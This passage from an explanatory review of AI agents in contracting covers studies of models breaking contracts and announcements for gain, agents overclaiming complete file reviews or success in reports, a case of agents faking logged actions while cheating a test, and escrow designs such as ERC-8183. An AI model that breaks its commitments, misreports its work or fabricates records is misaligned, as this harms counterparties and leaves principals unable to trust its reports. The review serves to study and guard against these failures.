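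If the labels are roughly right and the unclassified breaches resemble the classified ones, the models deliberately broke about 51% of contracts as clients and 19% as contractors.

### What a sentence in the prompt can change

Sajja and Zimmermann then added single instructions to the models' prompts. One was not to be the first to violate the contract, and to plan ahead so that the agent would never have to. Another said that this was a repeated game, so the agent might lose future contracts with the same partner if it violated this one. These instructions cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. General advice to plan ahead under uncertainty had less effect, as one would expect if most breaches were deliberate.

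Complying with their contracts cost the agents money. With both instructions in the prompt, the models' results as clients fell towards those of the complying program. Gemini 3.6 Flash still did better than the program, but only because it kept breaking some contracts. As contractors, the models' results fell well below the program's. A caterer that intends to keep its contract has to buy the right ingredients at the right time, and the models were worse at this than the program.

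The claim about a repeated game was untrue, since each game was played once. Sajja and Zimmermann also work out when real repetition would make compliance pay. Suppose that the two parties always notice a breach and that any breach ends their cooperation for good. Party $i$ then does best by keeping its contracts if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T_i - R_i}{T_i - P_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s gain from a contract that both sides keep, $T_i$ is its gain from breaking a contract that the other side keeps, and $P_i$ is its gain when both sides break the contract. The discount factor $\delta$ measures how much the next contract counts compared with this one, and can stand for the probability that there will be a next contract.

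In the labelling deal, suppose the client pays 25 after each batch. It gains 60 by paying in full, 85 by withholding the last payment, and nothing once cooperation has ended. It should pay in full if the chance of another job with the same contractor is at least 25/85, or about 29%. If it instead owes the whole 100 at the end, that chance must be at least 100/160, or 62.5%. A client that expects never to meet the contractor again has no such reason to pay.

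### Whether the prompts asked for it

A fair objection is that the models only did as they were told. The client's prompt instructs it to perform the contract "in a way that maximizes your private utility", defines utility as the money left over plus the value of the food, and states that a payment may be $0. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the principal cares about keeping its word. Under these instructions, a client that makes an unenforceable last payment wastes its principal's money, so GPT-5.6-Sol's 90% partly reflects how well it follows instructions.

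But the same sentence also tells the agent to perform the contract. People who work for a profit-seeking company do not usually take the pursuit of profit as permission to cheat its suppliers. The models also responded differently to identical instructions. As clients, Claude Opus 5 broke 27% of its contracts and GPT-5.6-Sol broke 90%.

The prompt is also plausible, since a company that deploys a purchasing agent will probably ask it to get good value and may not think to mention promises. The ContractSim rates apply to agents with instructions like these, not to agents whose principals have told them to honour their contracts. Those agents can behave quite differently, as the results with the added instructions show.

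The other party to the contract cannot read the agent's prompt, so it cannot check whether the prompt includes the instruction that prevents breaches. Adding that instruction costs the principal money, and most of the benefit goes to the partner. A principal that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave it out. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that compliance will need institutional incentives.

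### Announcements in one-shot games

Two other experiments tested public announcements of what an agent is about to do, which are simpler than the detailed exchange of promises in a contract. Game theorists call such announcements "cheap talk" because they bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round versions of six classic games, with three to five players. Eight of the models date from 2025 and one, Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024. Each model received the rules, its own announcement and those of the other players, and then chose its real action. The experimenters wrote the announcements themselves and covered every possible combination, so that all nine models had the same opportunities to gain by breaking their word.

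On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Many of these departures hurt nobody. In one game, three fishermen share a lake. If they catch more than nine fish in total, the lake collapses and nobody earns anything. If the model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each, keeping its promise would destroy the lake, while catching one fish would save it and benefit everyone. Shi and colleagues count this as a broken promise, but put it in a separate "win-win" category. When a win-win departure was available, the models took it 72.9% of the time. When they could gain only at the group's expense, which is much closer to a breach of contract, they did so 38.4% of the time.

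The public goods game is probably the most contract-like of the six games. Each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In a group of three, a player that holds back one token gains half a token, and each of the others loses half. GPT-5 broke its announcement in 83% of these scenarios, or five in six. An agent that always contributed nothing would have the same rate, because only one of the six possible announcements is zero. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B also had this rate, so the announcement seems to have made no difference to what these models contributed.

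Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in the public goods game, but it may have done so because it tended to repeat the announcement included in its prompt, not because it was honest. In another game, it also kept about 95% of its announcements, even though a different action would usually have benefited it without harming anyone.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1, another 2025 model, score the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. The reasoning did not mention the announcement in half of these cases. They conclude that most models broke promises without noticing, as a by-product of seeking the highest payoff. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so an agent may have noticed without saying so. ContractSim's models had the full contract and more room to reason, and nearly all the clients that broke it seemed to know they were doing so.

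### Announcements of the agents' own

An agent might take a promise more seriously if it made the promise itself. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then acted. It then rated its trust in each of the others, and its next prompt included those ratings. The models were Llama-4-Maverick (April 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

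The agents did not reliably keep promises they had made themselves. In groups where all five agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, depending on the game, and Llama-4-Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% in one game and 15.3% in another. Where the rates were highest, the agents had already described the deception in their private plans in more than 90% of cases. But in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. It broke the rest after hearing from the other agents.

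Groups of agents can break their announcements equally often and still earn different amounts. In one game, five diners agree to split the bill, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. A diner always does better by ordering the expensive one, but each earns 3 if all order cheaply and only 2 if none does. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and earned 2 each. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones and earned almost 3 each.

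In groups that mixed different models, some agents earned far less than others. A single Llama-4-Maverick agent among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents earned 0.02 a round, while the others earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order a cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered expensive ones. The gap did not close over ten rounds. Letting the Llama agent announce last made it slightly worse off, because it then heard and believed more false announcements.

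Experience made some agents more honest. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the dining game together, about nine in ten of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They had ordered expensive dishes all along, and their earnings never changed. Agents can evidently become more reliable by promising less, without doing more. Similarly, a labelling contractor might keep every promise because it never promises more than 85% accuracy.

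Neither experiment measures how often agents break contracts, because the players exchange no promises, nobody pays for an announcement, and all of them choose their final actions at the same time. The prompts also tell the agents to seek the best outcome for themselves, so the objection to ContractSim's prompts applies here. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. The repeated games add evidence that ContractSim's models did not break contracts merely because somebody else had written them, since agents also break their own promises and often plan to do so before making them.

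### The client's last payment

Ramchurn and colleagues describe the contracted agent as the one that may defect during execution. In ContractSim, clients defected too, and more often than contractors. Averaged over the three models, clients broke the contract first in 53.9% of games with the conditional complier, and contractors did so in 28.9%.

The order of moves probably explains much of the difference. A ContractSim contract ends with a payment, so the client acts last and the contractor cannot respond. If it ended with a delivery, the contractor would act last. But Claude Opus 5 broke more contracts as a contractor than as a client, so other factors also matter.

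Suppose the labelling client pays 25 after each batch and, like GPT-5.6-Sol, withholds the last payment nine times out of ten. The contractor then receives 77.5 on average instead of 100, and its gain falls from 40 to 17.5. To average 100 again, it would have to charge about 32 a batch. A client that always pays would then spend 129 on the same labels and gain 31 instead of 60. The contractor cannot easily offer that client a better price, because the client's honesty may depend on a line in a prompt that the contractor never sees. The contractor can ask for more of the money before the fourth batch, but then it has more to gain by not delivering that batch.

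## Outcome evaluation: comparing what was delivered with what was agreed

When the fourth batch of labels arrives, the client has to work out how much of the contract the contractor fulfilled. The answer affects what the client pays, whether it complains and whether it hires the contractor again. Suppose the contractor promised labels with 95% accuracy in three days for a price of 100, but took four days and got only 90% of the labels right.

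### Scoring the outcome

Ramchurn and colleagues compare the contract with the outcome one issue at a time. The client lists the issues, including any it expected without writing them down, and observes the value that each one took. The utility deviation of an issue is the utility of the delivered value, $v'_x$, minus the utility of the agreed value, $v_x$:

$$\Delta U_x = U_x(v'_x) - U_x(v_x)$$

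The deviation lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the contractor does better than it promised. To score the whole contract, the client multiplies each deviation by the issue's weight and adds the results:

| Issue | Agreed | Delivered | Utility agreed | Utility delivered | Deviation | Weight | Weight × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
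| Delivery | 3 days | 4 days | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| Price | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.79 | 0.58 | | | −0.21 |

During the negotiation, the client gave delivery in four days a utility of 0.7. It has since reserved computers for the third day, so delivery in four days is now worth only 0.6 to it. The outcome scores 0.61 under the utility function the client had when it signed, which it keeps on record. Judging by the older function stops a client from raising its standards after delivery, but leaves out losses the client suffered because it relied on the promised date.

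Unwritten expectations can matter more than the written terms. If the client also expected the contractor to delete the images, and gave deletion a weight of 0.2, it valued the contract at 0.83. If the contractor kept the images, the outcome is worth 0.46, and more than half of the shortfall comes from the deletion term, which the contractor never saw.

A client could instead give a single verdict of pass or fail. If it accepts only work that meets every term, this delivery fails, and so would an empty file. The verdict doesn't show which term the contractor missed or by how much. A contractor that knows it will miss 95% also has no reason to aim for 90% instead of 60%, and one that is sure to reach 95% has no reason to do better. In *A Reputation-based Framework for Honest Provenance Reporting*, Barakat, Taylor and colleagues (2021) call the use of success-or-failure outcomes a limitation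 of TRAVOS, an established trust model.

The graded score needs more precise measurement. If the client checks 100 labels and finds ten wrong, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%, which puts the contract's score between just under 0.5 and 0.73. The score also depends on weights that only the client knows, so the contractor can't predict or dispute it. And a good result on one issue can hide a failure on another, as with the late labels that scored 0.55 although the client couldn't use them. A sensible client would use pass-or-fail tests for essential terms and grade the rest.

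### Judging the work after using it

The client may not know the value of the labels when they arrive. Sierra and Debenham, in *Building Relationships with Trust*, therefore give a contract three dates. The agents sign it at time $t$ and have both done their parts by $t'$. The client evaluates the result at $t''$, after consuming what it received. Earlier models of trust compared a promise with an immediate observation of what the contractor did.

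On day four, the labelling client can count the files and check the delivery date. But it may not discover that the labels for night-time photographs are poor until weeks later, probably after it has paid, when the model it trained on them fails in the dark.

Sierra and Debenham also change what the client evaluates. The client rates how far the contractor's work served the client's interests, perhaps only as "good", "ok" or "bad". They choose a short scale because a client can predict which of three ratings it will give more easily than everything the contractor might do. They take a commitment to mean that an agent will try to act in its partner's interest, which is a higher standard than keeping to the written terms. For example, if the client's instructions contain an obvious mistake about night-time photographs, a contractor that notices the mistake and follows the instructions anyway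 has kept the contract but has not acted in the client's interest.

Judging by the eventual benefit can also be unfair. If the client trains its model badly, the labels will look worse than they are. To correct for this, the client has to know why the result was poor, which Sierra and Debenham consider too hard for artificial agents in general. An agent would need to know the circumstances of past jobs, predict those of the next one and judge which differences matter, which they think takes common sense that artificial agents lack.

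### Why the contractor fell short

The client can't tell from a deviation of −0.21 what caused it. The contractor may have been unable to do what the client expected, unwilling to do it, or unaware of the expectation. If it was unable, the client can agree to easier terms or hire another contractor. If it was unwilling, the client can change the payment schedule, and if it was unaware, the client can write the expectation down next time. In their model, Ramchurn and colleagues give a contractor that cheated the same score as one that was unable to deliver. They note that a satisfactory reason for poor work might leave the client's trust unchanged, but they leave such reasons to future research.

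Miles, Groth and Luck (2008), in *Handling Mitigating Circumstances for Electronic Contracts*, offer a procedure for deciding which excuses to accept. In their example, an engine manufacturer is contracted to keep an airline's planes supplied with working engines. If a plane stays on the ground too long for lack of an engine, the airline may deduct 30% from its monthly payment. But the airline wants to keep a good relationship with the manufacturer, so it accepts two excuses: that the airline was late in sending data about the engine's condition, or that it insisted on a particular parts supplier, which then delivered late. In either case, the airline sends a formal reprimand and deducts nothing.

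The procedure has four steps:

1. A monitoring agent notices that a plane has not had its service on time. It notifies the enforcer, which is often the party that the broken clause was meant to benefit.
2. The enforcer gathers the records that the agents made while they worked, which link each event to its causes. It fills gaps in them with rules. For example, if the engine data arrived less than ten hours before the monitor found the plane unserviced, the enforcer infers that the late data caused the delay.
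3. The enforcer compares the chain of causes with the patterns in its policy. One pattern is a violation caused by a missing service, which was in turn caused by late data.
4. If a pattern matches, the enforcer applies the response that the policy gives for it, such as the reprimand.

A similar rule could excuse part of the shortfall in the labelling deal. If the client sent the images a day late, the rule would excuse the fourth day (0.06 of the 0.21) but not the labelling errors (the other 0.15).

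The ten-hour rule bases the cause on timing alone, so it would excuse a manufacturer that had no spare engines and would have been late even if the data had come on time. Both excuses in the example also stem from something the airline did, which makes them unusually easy to accept. The airline has to decide whether to publish its policy, because a manufacturer that knows the policy can work out which failures the airline will excuse. Miles, Groth and Luck call their work preliminary and had not tested it in practice.

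Excuses that involve other parties are harder to judge. Miles and Griffiths, in *Incorporating Mitigating Circumstances into Reputation Assessment*, describe patterns for two such excuses, a freak event such as a flood and an unreliable subcontractor. The subcontractor pattern requires evidence that the contractor used the subcontractor on the failed job, that the subcontractor probably caused the failure, and that the contractor has since stopped using it. A flaw that appears in both the subcontractor's part and the finished work can be evidence of cause. For example, if a website looks poor because its images are low-resolution, the client checks whether the subcontractor supplied them that way. If the job was late, the client checks whether the subcontractor took a large share of the time.

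The same reasoning can count against a contractor. If a job went well because of a subcontractor that the contractor no longer uses, the good result is weak evidence about the contractor's next job. One objection to excusing a contractor for a subcontractor's failure is that choosing a bad subcontractor is itself a mistake. Miles and Griffiths acknowledge this but leave it out of their model.

All these methods need records of what happened, and most of the records come from the contractor. Barakat and colleagues note that a contractor may withhold them because they are expensive to keep or make it look bad. It may also invent an excuse, since a contractor that was unwilling to do the work has an incentive to claim that it was unable to. Barakat and colleagues propose checking each excuse against the accounts of other agents involved, and basing a contractor's reputation partly on whether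 it provides truthful records.

### What the contractor reports

The labelling client can observe the delivery date and the price directly, and can estimate the accuracy from a sample. It can't observe whether the contractor looked at every image or checked the difficult ones twice, as promised. Sierra and Debenham address this problem with an institutional agent that promptly and accurately tells the others what has happened. Most clients of language-model agents have no such observer and rely on the message the agent writes when it finishes.

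Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how accurate these messages are. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a large set of files and writes a short summary. In one task, the agent audits the security of a billing service with 100 files, and in another it checks 240 files of mathematical proofs. Each task's files fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once, so an agent could read them all.

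Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues recorded everything the agents opened and counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

Leaving files unread is not necessarily bad work, since a reviewer may search for likely problems instead of reading everything. But the client needs to know about it, and in 80.4% of the incomplete runs the agent misled the client. It either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The table shows five of the models and the total for all twelve:

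| Model | Runs with every file read | Incomplete runs: admitted it | Incomplete runs: did not mention it | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

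When its review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 usually did not disclose this, though it rarely made a false claim. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or made a false claim. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were not more honest about incomplete reviews.

These figures limit how far a claim of completeness can be trusted. Agents read every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if they claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of such claims would be true.

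Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four serious defects in each task, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers and a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%. A false claim still does more harm than an admission, because a client that believes the review was complete has no reason to have somebody read the remaining files.

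In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues compared agents required to divide the work among subagents with agents required to work alone. Using subagents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3% and lowered the share of all runs in which the agent misled the client from 46% to about 31%. But when a review was incomplete, agents with subagents misled the client 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% for agents working alone. A contractor that subcontracts may have this problem too, because it must summarise work it didn't do. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

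The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues built the tasks from large, scattered sets of files partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Another Claude model judged whether each report was misleading, but ordinary software determined which files the agent had read.

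### Reports in everyday work

Agents also make false claims when nobody has designed a task to provoke them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 work reports with logs shared by software developers who had used coding agents on their own projects. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the logs contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more.

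To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they examined 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. Some claims belong to more than one category:

| What was wrong | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
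| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why an audio player was silent as an established cause |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a check of the old one |

The agents had usually done real work. The one that reported "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. A client checking for signs of effort would have found plenty, but the work was not where the client needed it. Similarly, a labelling contractor could produce four good batches but upload an earlier draft of the third.

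After a challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of work by the agent, though half of the cases took the agent less than six minutes. These times exclude the developer's own reading and thinking. They also cover only problems that somebody noticed, so they don't measure the harm from false claims that a client believed.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents that had failed a task reported success, and found that the rate varied by setting. In customer-service tasks where only the agent could act on the system, the rate was 45% to 48%. In telecom tasks where the customer could also act on it, the rate was 3%, perhaps because it is harder to claim success when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Among coding agents that had to state whether they had succeeded,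 the rate was 75.8%.

The problem is also becoming more prominent as agents improve. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. These objections became rarer over time, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports by the agent.

### False reports without defection

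A contractor that labels carelessly but reports careful work may be defecting, but an agent can also write a false report without choosing to cheat. OverclaimBench counts a report as an overclaim if the agent's own record contradicts it, whatever the agent intended. Smyth and colleagues did not pressure the agents to finish or reward them for claiming they had, whereas the clients in ContractSim gained money by withholding a payment.

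Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, both to do with training, but do not test either. The first is that developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a person or another model rates highly. If the rater sees only the final report, a convincing claim of success is rewarded as much as real success, and an honest admission of a gap may be rewarded less. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims that its model o3 made about its own actions. The second explanation is that the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have taught them the difference between finishing a job and saying they had, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs.

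OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the client in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Some false reports seem to come from a failure to look closely. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to approve it. When the model approved the proof, it often wrote out the flawed step correctly without mentioning the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected.

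An agent's report can also describe what it planned instead of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, actions and final reports in coding sessions from the collection that Yang and colleagues used. In general, the reports did not resemble the plans more than they resembled the actions. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan. For example, a labelling agent that planned to check every batch twice but skipped the second check on the last one might still report checking them all twice.

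Bad labels are equally bad for the client whether the contractor lied or made a mistake, but the remedies differ. A fine gives a dishonest contractor a reason to stop lying but has no direct effect on an agent that misreports by mistake. It may still lead that agent's principal to choose a better model or check reports before sending them.

### What checking the records adds

To find out whether a report is true, a client can compare it with a log of the agent's actions. The software that runs the agent usually records every file the agent opens and every command it runs, and the agent does not write this log itself. Across 5,851 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report referred to only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A short report gives clients little to check, but it is not dishonest, since most clients don't want a list of every file the agent opened.

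Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, that uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the log. It found 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When they gave the same model the log and simply asked it to find such claims, it found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were correct.

A language model can judge an outcome badly even when it has the records. Advani had five models judge whether agents had succeeded and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the customer-service tasks, no model scored above 0.65, because the judges relied on confident closing language. On the coding tasks, where they had a record of the agent's actions, they reached only 0.54 and seemed to judge by how much the agent had done. Simple programs that counted words scored 0.83 and 0.95 on the same tasks,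 and Advani recommends using them to choose which jobs to examine more closely. FaithDetector did better than Advani's judges, probably in part because it checked one claim at a time, though the two studies used different tasks.

A log can show that a report is false even when the work looks fine. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both test cases. The log showed that it had never run that version. *AgentSWE* counts a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it, so an agent that tests its work honestly and then fails a later test has not made a false report. A labelling client should make the same distinction, since a contractor that truthfully reports 95% accuracy on its own sample may reach only 90% on the client's.

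The log can show that the contractor opened an image, but not that it considered the image carefully. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report 16.8% of the planted defects even when they had seen all the evidence for them. A contractor that controls its own log can also falsify it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into agents that hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected somebody to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions.

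### What checking costs

Reading logs takes time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied sessions that averaged about 61 actions each, and they cite research in which people found such logs cumbersome to check. In that research, an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A language model reads faster but may be too lenient. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check claims against the logs, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader had judged unsupported.

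The log also burdens the contractor, which has to keep it and may reveal its methods, its subcontractors or other clients' data by handing it over. The contractor may therefore charge more for a job it has to document.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the client concentrate on the claims its next decision depends on. When the contractor says the work is finished, the client should ask which requirements were tested and under what conditions. When the contractor reports a test result, the client should ask whether the test used the delivered version. A wrong count of files may not matter, but whether the contractor corrected a fault in the labels matters a great deal if the client is about to train a model on them.

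How much a check is worth depends on what the client can do with the result. Let $f$ be the chance that the report hides careless work, $d$ the chance that the check detects it, and $L$ the amount the client saves by finding out. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worthwhile if it costs less than

$$f \times d \times L$$

Careless labels are worth 100 to the client instead of 160, a loss of 60. If one report in ten hides careless labelling and the check catches 87% of those, the check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.87 × 60 = 5.2. This assumes that the client still holds at least 60 of the price and can keep it. If the client has already paid in full and can't get a refund, the check saves nothing on this job and can only help it decide whom to hire next.

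The contractor, for its part, has only the client's word that 10% of the labels are wrong, unless somebody else measures them too.

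## Escrow and independent evaluators

A third party can hold the client's money or the contractor's labels until both sides have done their part, and it can judge whether the labels are good enough. Safekeeping requires only honesty, but judging also requires skill, and most of the remaining opportunities for defection arise during judging.

### Holding the money and the goods

Sandholm and Wang worked out when two agents can complete an exchange alone, and also analysed exchanges with a trusted third party. An online third party takes part in every exchange, while an offline one gets involved only if an exchange fails. What either can achieve depends on the fees it charges and on what an agent loses by defecting.

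In the labelling deal, an online third party would hold both items. The client deposits 100, the contractor labels the images and deposits the files, and the third party swaps them. If one deposit is missing at the deadline, the third party returns the other. Neither agent can leave with both the money and the labels, so the exchange is safe even when both exit costs are zero. The client should deposit first, because otherwise the contractor might spend 60 on labels for a client that never deposits the money. The deal is still worth signing as long as the client's share of the third party's fee is below 60 and the contractor's is below 40. A fee of 5% of the price, or 5, easily meets this condition.

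With an offline party, the agents deal with each other directly. Suppose the client pays 25 after each batch, so it could gain 25 by withholding the last payment. It has left a deposit $D$ with the third party, which gives the deposit to the contractor if it upholds a complaint. If the third party rules correctly with probability $r$, a cheating client loses $rD$ on average, so $rD$ must be at least 25. The fee for complaining, $k$, matters too:

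$$(1-r)D < k < rD$$

If the fee is above $rD$, a cheated contractor won't complain, and the client can safely keep the last payment. If it is below $(1-r)D$, a contractor that has been paid in full gains by complaining and hoping for a wrong ruling. With a deposit of $D = 50$ and rulings that are right 80% of the time ($r = 0.8$), the fee has to be between 10 and 40.

An offline third party adds little overhead when the exchange goes smoothly, because nobody needs to call on it. But either kind of third party has to be able to tell finished labels from a file of random words.

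### ERC-8183, state by state

In the draft standard ERC-8183, a program holds the money and a named evaluator judges the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, wrote it for Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Ethereum can run programs, known as smart contracts, that hold money and release it under fixed rules. Each job is in one of six states:

| State | Who can act | Next state | Phase |
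|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Client or contractor sets the price; client pays it in or cancels | Funded or Rejected | Negotiation |
| Funded | Contractor submits work; evaluator can reject; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund | Submitted, Rejected or Expired | Execution |
| Submitted | Evaluator approves or rejects; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund | Completed, Rejected or Expired | Outcome evaluation |
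| Completed | Nobody | None: the contractor has the money, minus any fees | Finished |
| Rejected | Nobody | None: the client has any money it paid in | Finished |
| Expired | Nobody | None: the client has its money back | Finished |

The client names the evaluator when it creates the job, before anyone has set a price. Kollingbaum and Norman's registration phase also settles early who will judge. The evaluator can be another agent, a program or the client itself.

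The designers wanted a minimal set of rules that others could build on. According to MPost's *Virtuals Protocol Unveils New ERC-8183 Standard To Enable Trustless Commerce*, the standard deliberately leaves out procedures for negotiation, pricing and disputes. There is no appeal against a rejection. Once the client has paid in, it can't withdraw the money by itself before the deadline, which protects a contractor that has started work. The deadline also protects the client from a contractor that never delivers.

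The standard's example code is weaker than its text in places. In the text, the client states the price it expects when it pays, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The code omits this check, so a contractor could raise the price from 100 to 150 just before the client pays, if the client has authorised the program to take that much. The code also lets an administrator replace the program, or raise the fees to 100% of the price while jobs are under way. Agents that use this code have to trust the administrator as well as the evaluator.

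ERC-8183 was still a draft in late November 2026, but some companies had already built on it. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that the blockchains World Chain and BNB Chain have adopted it, and Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* lists working addresses on a BNB test network. In the *ERC-8183* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer welcomed the first production deployment they knew of. Two outside services were acting as evaluators on that developer's own test network. These reports show that developers are interested, but not how many paid jobs the standard has settled or how often the parties disagreed.

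Some participants in the discussion of *ERC-8183* objected to its title, "Agentic Commerce", because the standard describes ordinary escrow and works the same way for people. One implementer replied that "the protocol is escrow; the audience is agents". The objection is fair, and because the standard is ordinary escrow, it also has escrow's old weaknesses.

### A client that judges its own order

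A client that names itself as evaluator can wait for the labels, read them, reject them and recover its 100. Both sides then end up as if the client had promised to pay on delivery and refused, and the escrow has proved only that the client had the money.

Naming an independent evaluator removes the client's power to reject, but the client may still benefit from a rejection. Sandholm and Wang's online party would return rejected labels to the contractor. An ERC-8183 escrow never holds the labels. The contractor submits only a short reference to them, such as a hash (a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), and sends the files by another route. If the files reach the client before the verdict, the client keeps them even if the evaluator rejects them.

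The contractor can avoid this by sending the files only to the evaluator, which passes them on after approving them. The evaluator then holds the files as well as judging them, so both sides have to trust it with both jobs.

For some goods, a program can hold both sides' items. Crapis and colleagues describe an add-on, or "hook", for a job in which a contractor converts one digital currency into another. The contractor must deposit the converted currency when it submits, and the client receives it only if the evaluator approves. This protects the last step of the exchange, but in the example as written, the contractor receives the client's capital in advance, as soon as the client funds the job. If the contractor never submits, the escrow refunds the service fee but not the capital.

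### When no verdict arrives

The evaluator may also do nothing. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, even though the contractor has submitted the work. The contractor can't tell whether the evaluator's software crashed or the client paid the evaluator to stay silent.

Paying the contractor by default would reverse the problem, since a contractor with bad labels would then gain from silence. Still, one participant in the ERC-8183 discussion argued that payment should be the default because disputes are rare in a healthy market. That would make the evaluator an offline party. BNB Chain's version partly does this by using UMA, a service that accepts a claim unless somebody challenges it in time. It works if the client checks the labels promptly and can afford to challenge them.

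In the thread on *ERC-8183*, an operator of a reputation service proposed a smaller change. The evaluator would record its verdict in a program, and anyone could then use that record to release the money. The evaluator would no longer need to be online when the money is released, but it would still have to reach a verdict before the deadline.

For work that a program can check, the contractor can do without the evaluator's cooperation. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested this with the example escrow on a private copy of Ethereum. The task was to compute the hash of a document, which has exactly one correct answer. They constructed cases in which the evaluator approved wrong answers, rejected right ones, stayed silent or acted late:

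| Who decides | Wrong answers paid | Right answers paid before the deadline | Payments after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Checking program that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Checking program that the contractor can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

Sun and colleagues chose the evaluator's behaviour, so these figures show which failures each design allows, not how often they occur in real markets. A correct checking program stops payment for wrong answers, but an honest contractor also needs a way to start the program. Someone also has to pay to run the check on Ethereum, which used 3 to 21 times as much computation as an ordinary approval.

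The late payments come from a gap in the original escrow's rules, which let the evaluator approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund. The client and the evaluator can therefore race to get their instructions onto the ledger first.

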